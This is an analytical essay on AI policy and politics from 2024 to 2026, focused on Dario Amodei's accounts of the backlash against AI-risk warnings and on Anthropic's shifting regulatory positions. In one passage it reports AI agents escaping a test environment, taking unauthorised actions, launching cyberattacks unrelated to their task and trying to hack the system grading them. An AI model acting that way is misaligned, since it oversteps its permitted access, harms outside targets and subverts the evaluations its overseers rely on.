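The sharpest break followed the presidential election of November 2024. The Republican platform of that July had promised to repeal Biden's AI order because it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The platform objected to regulation and political bias and did not mention predictions of extinction. Musk, the most famous signatory of the pause letter, spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump, so people who shared the alarm about AI could evidently still support him. The change of president explains why federal policy turned so abruptly while public opinion and the states did not follow. It cannot explain the veto of SB 1047, because a Democrat vetoed that bill before the election, objecting to its design.

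Competition with China became more urgent in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones at a reported fraction of the cost. American technology shares plunged on 27 January, and Trump called the release a wake-up call. By then he had revoked Biden's order and signed his own. The release therefore does little to explain those decisions, but it better explains the July action plan, whose title refers to winning a race.

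Investment is harder to date because it grew throughout the period. On 21 January 2025 Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank as they announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Amodei writes that data centres account for a substantial part of American economic growth, which ties the government's political interests to the financial interests of large technology companies. He adds in a footnote that this growth comes from companies building for profits they expect later, since AI has not yet made the economy much more productive. A government in that position has a reason to avoid frightening investors, whatever it thinks of doomers. Investment can also help explain why European leaders, who had no Republican platform to carry out, were promoting AI spending in Paris.

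The industry's largest political campaign came too late to have started the swing. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), began work in August 2025, after the Paris summit and the action plan. It had more than $100 million from Andreessen's firm and other AI investors and executives. Mowshowitz's theory of a coordinated effort therefore has to rest on earlier lobbying and donations. Andreessen had endorsed Trump in July 2024, partly because of technology policy, but this is clearer evidence of one investor's influence than of coordination.

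Vice President Vance's speech in Paris is the best evidence for Amodei's version. Vance mocked the title of the earlier summit and said that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He plainly thought safety had become an easy target. But the summit he mocked had produced a cautious, non-binding declaration. He also warned that large companies might ask for safety rules to protect themselves, which was Sacks's complaint.

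In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei gave another explanation. He wrote that policymakers preferred laissez-faire because AI had looked mundane to people who judged it by what it could do at the time, "similar perhaps to the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency". This explanation doesn't depend on alarmists. Considered with the election and the money, it suggests that the alarmist voices of 2023–24 were at most a contributing cause. They gave their opponents something to ridicule, but calling the backlash "inevitable" is much too strong, because those opponents had independent reasons to resist regulation and gained power for mostly unrelated reasons.

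### Gavin Baker's charge against Amodei

By August 2026 many Americans had turned against AI companies, and especially against the construction of data centres. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had complained in April about predictions of "extreme things" that had not come true, as Angelo (2026) reported. In August Gavin Baker, a technology investor, blamed Amodei by name, on X and on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. He said that Amodei's warnings had helped turn the public against AI, and that Amodei had "lost the argument" on regulation and should become "a more positive advocate for his own industry", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He’s Not an AI Pessimist*. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, adds that Baker feared the United States would lose its lead in AI because of the hostility.

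Amodei denied on X that he had lost the argument. The Trump administration was reportedly planning to test the most advanced models before release, which he supported. Six months earlier, most of the industry had still been trying to block state regulation without offering a federal alternative. Amodei also answered the charge of regulatory capture, saying that Anthropic designs its proposals to slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Sacks was not persuaded and predicted that AI models would wait in long queues for approval, like drivers at a department of motor vehicles.

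Amodei agreed that people view AI negatively but doubted that he or any other AI leader was the main cause. "I think it is fundamentally a crisis of trust," he wrote, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026). He argued that ordinary people had for decades suspected companies and governments of cheating them, and that AI was only the latest case. He thought "actually curing cancer" would win them back but a "glitzy marketing campaign" would not. He considered it fairer to criticise AI companies for failing to deliver the benefits they had promised. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also blamed social media clips for making his statements sound gloomier than they were. The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* reports an OpenAI employee's reply that drug companies deliver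 medical advances all the time and people still distrust them.

The timing mostly favours Amodei over Baker. Pew's measure of public concern did jump between December 2022 and August 2023, a period that included the pause letter and the extinction statement, but also the months when millions of people first used ChatGPT. Concern then stayed level for two years, including in June 2025, days after Amodei publicly warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Active opposition came later. Fortune (2026) found no meaningful public backlash in May 2023, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers, and dated the turning point to around February 2026.

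Baker could point out that Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* only weeks before that turning point. But a 38-page essay is unlikely to have caused local campaigns against data centres, and the campaigners often had different complaints from his. In Axios' *Let data reign* (2026), Baker defends data centres partly by arguing that newer ones can use much less fresh water. Amodei had called worries about water misguided in January. His warnings about jobs are a more likely influence, because people do fear for their jobs, but surveys cannot easily separate the effect of his forecasts from that of actual layoffs and new products.

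### Whether his two explanations fit together

Amodei's answer to Baker does not contradict his January argument outright. In January he was explaining why politicians turned against people who warn about AI risk, and in August why the public had turned against AI. He also blamed the least sensible speakers but defended a different group, the leaders of AI companies. Extreme warnings could have discredited safety advocates in Washington even if his own warnings had little effect on public opinion.

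The two explanations are still hard to reconcile. In January he treated language as powerful enough to make a national political reaction inevitable. By August he was dismissing "all this stuff about messaging and marketing" and looking for causes that went back decades. Both explanations also clear Anthropic of blame. In practice he seems to have thought messaging mattered, since Ma notes that he had recently softened his jobs forecast while Anthropic prepared to go public.

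In June, Amodei had gone further than in his reply to Baker. He rejected "completely" the view, popular in the industry, that AI has a public relations problem. He wrote that people were worried because they "correctly perceive that its risks are real", not because the heads of AI companies had failed to be cheerful enough. This explanation differs from a general distrust of companies, although people may reasonably fear a technology more when they distrust its builders. Amodei also called public concern "in response to this transparency" a sign of democratic accountability at work. This concedes some of Baker's point, since it implies that honest warnings make people more worried and that Amodei wanted them to have that effect.

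Amodei's reasoning in June and August could also apply to the politicians of 2025. If voters' hostility to AI has deeper causes than the way executives talk, politicians' hostility to AI regulation probably also has deeper causes than the way Yudkowsky writes.

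## Whether polarization brought gridlock, and whether Anthropic stayed consistent

Amodei wrote that observers in 2023–24 could already see AI risk becoming "culturally polarized and therefore gridlocked". Days after the essay came out, the columnist John Herrman argued in New York Magazine that AI debates had become polarized. In the copy of his column on QOSHE, he called the partisan frame for them "inapt but mandatory". He put Amodei on the liberal side, perhaps with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and thought Sam Altman of OpenAI joined whichever side he needed at the time.

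Amodei had given his opponents reasons to call him partisan. He had donated to liberal causes, criticised Trump, and mentioned "the horror we're seeing in Minnesota" when he announced the essay. His proposals could look partisan too. *Dario Amodei’s Warnings About AI Are About Politics, Too* (jmason.ie, 2026) compared the essay, with the AI taken out, to "a social-democratic electoral platform". A Republican who dislikes redistribution has a reason to distrust a warning that comes with proposals for it. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Defense Department over how the military could use its models. Before the end of February, Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk.

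### American politics turns back towards risk

Republicans had been dismissing AI risk because a company they considered liberal kept raising it. Several events in the spring and summer of 2026 made that partisan response harder to maintain.

In April Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* said that executives "finally seem to have scared themselves", along with the corporations that license their products. Amodei wrote in June that Mythos had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved that AI models had become tools of national strategic importance. He was describing his own product, but the government had also begun to act. He thanked the Trump administration for an executive order that moved "incrementally" towards a greater role for government, though it did not include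 the mandatory testing he wanted.

In the same essay, Amodei called policymakers "unusually open to forward-looking actions". He attributed this to clear evidence of AI's risks, early experience of its economic benefits and disruption, and a "remarkable public backlash against unregulated approaches". But according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, his proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

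Opposition to data centres crossed party lines. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64 per cent of respondents did not think building data centres rapidly was good and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Over the summer, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both moved to pause or restrict construction, although each had earlier welcomed the industry. But someone can oppose a data centre without fearing that AI will escape human control, and Amodei saw the hostility as largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties.

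People inside the industry became more alarmed for different reasons. In a July letter, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a sealed test environment. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours, according to Fortune (2026). Both later paused some training after their agents took unauthorised actions in the real world. In the worst case, which involved the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI agents launched cyberattacks unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them.

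### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios counted 142 million views of his post on X within about a day and a half. Evan Hubinger, who still leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

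Politicians from both parties responded almost at once. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first". Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban on state AI laws a year earlier, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said AI needed guardrails. A commentator at The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, was certain the episode was "an op" to win more regulation, but thought the concerns "still should be taken seriously".

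The episode is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that alarming language had made a backlash inevitable. Coxon's language was about as stark as any in 2023, yet it brought Cruz and Sanders closer together. Earlier warnings had achieved much less. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post with one that drew 6.1 million views, by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril" and reached about one million in two days. Leike's wording was milder than Coxon's, but Sharma's was not, so starkness cannot explain the difference in reach.

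Lichtenberg thinks political conditions had changed. When Coxon posted, most Americans already opposed data centres near their homes. Hinton could not draw on that grievance in 2023, and it was only just spreading when Sharma resigned. The summer's incidents also gave Coxon's followers examples to cite, and colleagues still at Anthropic vouched for him.

Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a belief more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and an accident of timing can start it. Coxon's audience is therefore weak evidence that he persuaded anyone with his argument. His warning seems to have set off a reaction for which incidents and local grievances had already prepared people. This counts against Amodei's word "inevitable",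 but it gives little support to the view that stark warnings work by themselves.

### Trump, the sceptics and Europe

A reaction against the alarm came within a week. Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" and posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, thought the industry's fears were overstated and said companies could "self-police".

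Trump then moved towards voluntary safety measures but still rejected strong laws. In October he set up an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Reuters reported in early November that he did not mind guardrails if they left the United States well placed against China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The White House also issued an accord on superintelligence. Amodei said it recommended steps like his own proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies.

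Andrew Sharp, a technology commentator, objects to the alarm itself in *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026). He recommends treating AI researchers as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong", and points out that in 2019 Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI thought GPT-2, a weak model by later standards, too dangerous to release. He also doubts that a rogue AI could get past the human checks on nuclear launches or destroy the offline backups that banks keep. His doubts about these particular scenarios are reasonable, but the GPT-2 episode is weak evidence about agents that, unlike GPT-2, had already attacked outside targets unprompted.

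Sharp's complaint is partly cultural. He finds today's AI leaders "jittery and off-putting and profoundly secular" and contrasts them with Bob Noyce, a preacher's son and varsity athlete who helped found the chip industry. This is a clear example of the cultural divide Amodei had predicted, though Sharp does not present it as a dispute between Republicans and Democrats.

Europe was meanwhile easing its rules. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect on 27 July, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. These duties concern particular uses of AI, such as hiring, so the delay is little evidence of European attitudes to catastrophe. The amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images. Still, it is hard to describe 2026 as a worldwide swing back towards concern about risk when the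 EU was delaying parts of its main AI law.

### Bipartisan bills and no federal law

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026, though most of the prominent proposals had sponsors from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act, which would make large developers publish safety frameworks that address catastrophic risk. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring a "kill switch" and letting the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working on another bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

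None of them had enough support in September. Many disagreements were about preemption, where federal law overrides state law. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that when the sponsors released a draft in June, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Some Democrats opposed it for the same reason. Republicans were also divided. Hawley wanted formal testing, while the retiring senator Thom Tillis rejected Trump's word "hoax" but thought the industry should start by regulating itself.

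Congress also had little time. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in mid-September that the chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially gone. News From The States (2026), in *‘Dumbfounds us all’*, thought the only plausible step before then was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs.

Amodei was therefore right about gridlock in Congress, but it is doubtful that polarization caused it. Members of both parties took the risks seriously and wrote bills together. They could not agree on what states should give up in return, and Republican leaders would not oppose the president. Loyalty to Trump is a partisan obstacle, but a narrower one than a polarized public. The gridlock also did not extend to the states, since Illinois passed a transparency law, SB 315, in early 2026. The midterms may weaken the obstacle in Congress. Smith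 (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects Democrats to hold both chambers from January and considers a federal standard possible, though Trump could still veto one.

### Anthropic's positions in date order

Amodei also claimed that Anthropic had kept to the same cautious, evidence-based approach during these years, whether or not talk of risk was popular. The table lists the company's main positions alongside the politics of the time.

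| Date | Position of Amodei or Anthropic | Political setting |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Models should pass safety tests before release | Leaders discuss extinction in public |
| July–August 2024 | Asks for a weaker SB 1047, then gives the amended bill cautious support | Risk prominent, but the bill contested |
| 2025 | Supports SB 53 and RAISE; opposes a ban on state laws | White House pursues opportunity |
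| January 2026 | Calls substantially slowing AI untenable | White House still pursues opportunity |
| June 2026 | Binding tests, with government power to block a release | Policymakers "unusually open" |
| September 2026 | Companies must slow the growth of capabilities | Alarm in Congress; Trump hostile |
| October 2026 | Leaked draft bill with narrow blocking powers | Congress gridlocked; Trump sets up a task force |
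| November 2026 | Speed limits in law; delays its own next model | Democrats about to take Congress |

Anthropic's requests for regulation became weaker between 2023 and 2025 and much stronger in 2026. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that new models should have to pass rigorous tests before public release, and compared AI with cars and aeroplanes. He also warned that the science of such tests was in its infancy. In June 2026 he made much the same request and comparison, but now specified tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government power to block models that failed.

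Amodei gives two explanations for the years in between. One is his January argument that nobody yet knew which rules would work, which he says is why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047. Anthropic first asked legislators to drop the provisions allowing enforcement before harm had occurred, and Amodei later told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The other is political. He writes that transparency laws and export controls were "not enough", but "have felt like all that was possible".

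That second explanation matters for the consistency claim because it means Anthropic's public requests in 2025 reflected what politicians would accept as well as what the company thought the evidence required. Asking for what one can get is not dishonest, and Anthropic did take unpopular positions that year, such as opposing the moratorium on state laws. But a reader of the January footnote would not learn that the company had lowered its requests.

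Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, called Amodei's January essay "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work". This is a fair judgment of his beliefs. Amodei has said since 2023 that AI might do catastrophic harm and that companies should build it anyway, but carefully. His policy requests have varied much more than his beliefs.

### From "untenable" to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The largest change came within eight months. In January Amodei argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, even by mutual agreement, authoritarian countries would keep going. Then, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in bold type that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree to limit unchecked progress, and that governments seek an understanding with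 authoritarian states.

He gave two reasons. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also said the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable but no better behaved swarm might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. A later estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, supported the first reason, at least for Anthropic. It found that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

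Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because it "made little sense back then". He argued that nobody could have used the extra time well, since the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them for alignment problems, in his view, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he said, the models had become "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

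This is a serious argument against the timing of the pause letter, but it doesn't answer the letter's whole case. A pause could also provide time to write laws, build testing institutes and negotiate with China, none of which requires a deceptive model to study. Amodei concedes part of this when he adds that pacing would give society more time for public deliberation. The proposals do differ, since pacing would let companies keep training stronger models under conditions, while the letter would have halted that training. Under both, however, companies would slow down together, with outside verification and government help. In January Amodei had called such a slowdown untenable, and he had accused the loudest voices of 2023–24 of demanding extreme measures without evidence. Someone who signed the letter could fairly say that he now supports something close to what they demanded.

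Amodei's new evidence of faster progress and a dangerous incident makes slowing down more desirable, but it does not make China more likely to cooperate, which was his reason in January for thinking a slowdown could not work. The changes that improved the prospects for an agreement were mostly political. The industry had endorsed the July letter, and Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to his September essay. Adjusting to such changes is sensible, because the feasibility of an agreement depends on who will join it, but it means that he was responding to politics as well as to evidence.

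### The leaked bill and the delayed model

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Officials would also have had to convince a court that the danger was imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law.

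Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft, saying that it put the June proposals into legislative language and that the pacing ideas were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people who circulate a bill are showing lawmakers what they want, and that offering this one as late as September was a very bad sign. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to rewrite wording that would have overridden some state laws.

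The private October draft was weaker than Amodei's public essays before and after it, which undermines Cimino's defence. In June Amodei wanted testing by either a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorised and inspected. The October draft did not require evaluators to have a licence. At the end of November he again asked for testing by agencies or by organisations they license. He also wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

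In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but he no longer listed substantial slowing as impossible. Alongside the essay, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic itself would try a 14-day wait.

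In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, argues that Amodei has been consistent in another way, always calling for regulation but only the sort that gives Anthropic an advantage. He thinks Amodei is sincere, yet notes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public", and expects evaluators with desks at Anthropic to end up applying for jobs there. The leaked draft fits this account well. The training delay fits it less easily, because Anthropic's American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind, though investors did not treat the delay as a sacrifice and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day.

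### Telling evidence from politics

In 2026 the evidence and the politics moved in the same direction, so one would expect tougher requests from Amodei whichever he was following. It counts in his favour that he had said in January that signs of concrete and imminent danger would change his mind, and that he asked for stronger rules once he thought they had appeared. Anthropic had also endorsed the July letter on pacing well before Coxon resigned, so it was not simply reacting to 142 million views.

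Periods when evidence and politics diverge are more informative. In 2025 models were becoming more capable while Washington lost interest in risk, and Anthropic asked for less than it had in 2023, partly because it thought nothing more was possible. Private requests are also informative, because a company gains no public credit for them. The requests in the October draft were more modest than those Amodei was making in public. Both cases suggest that politics shaped the company's proposals, even if evidence shaped Amodei's beliefs.

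The new Congress could provide a harder test of Anthropic's consistency. If Democrats offer a bill that could pass and would let officials hold back a profitable Claude model, Anthropic will have to decide whether to support it. A year without incidents would also be a test if it made voters lose interest in AI risk. Amodei would then have to keep asking for binding limits while talk of risk was unpopular again, or explain which new evidence had made them unnecessary.
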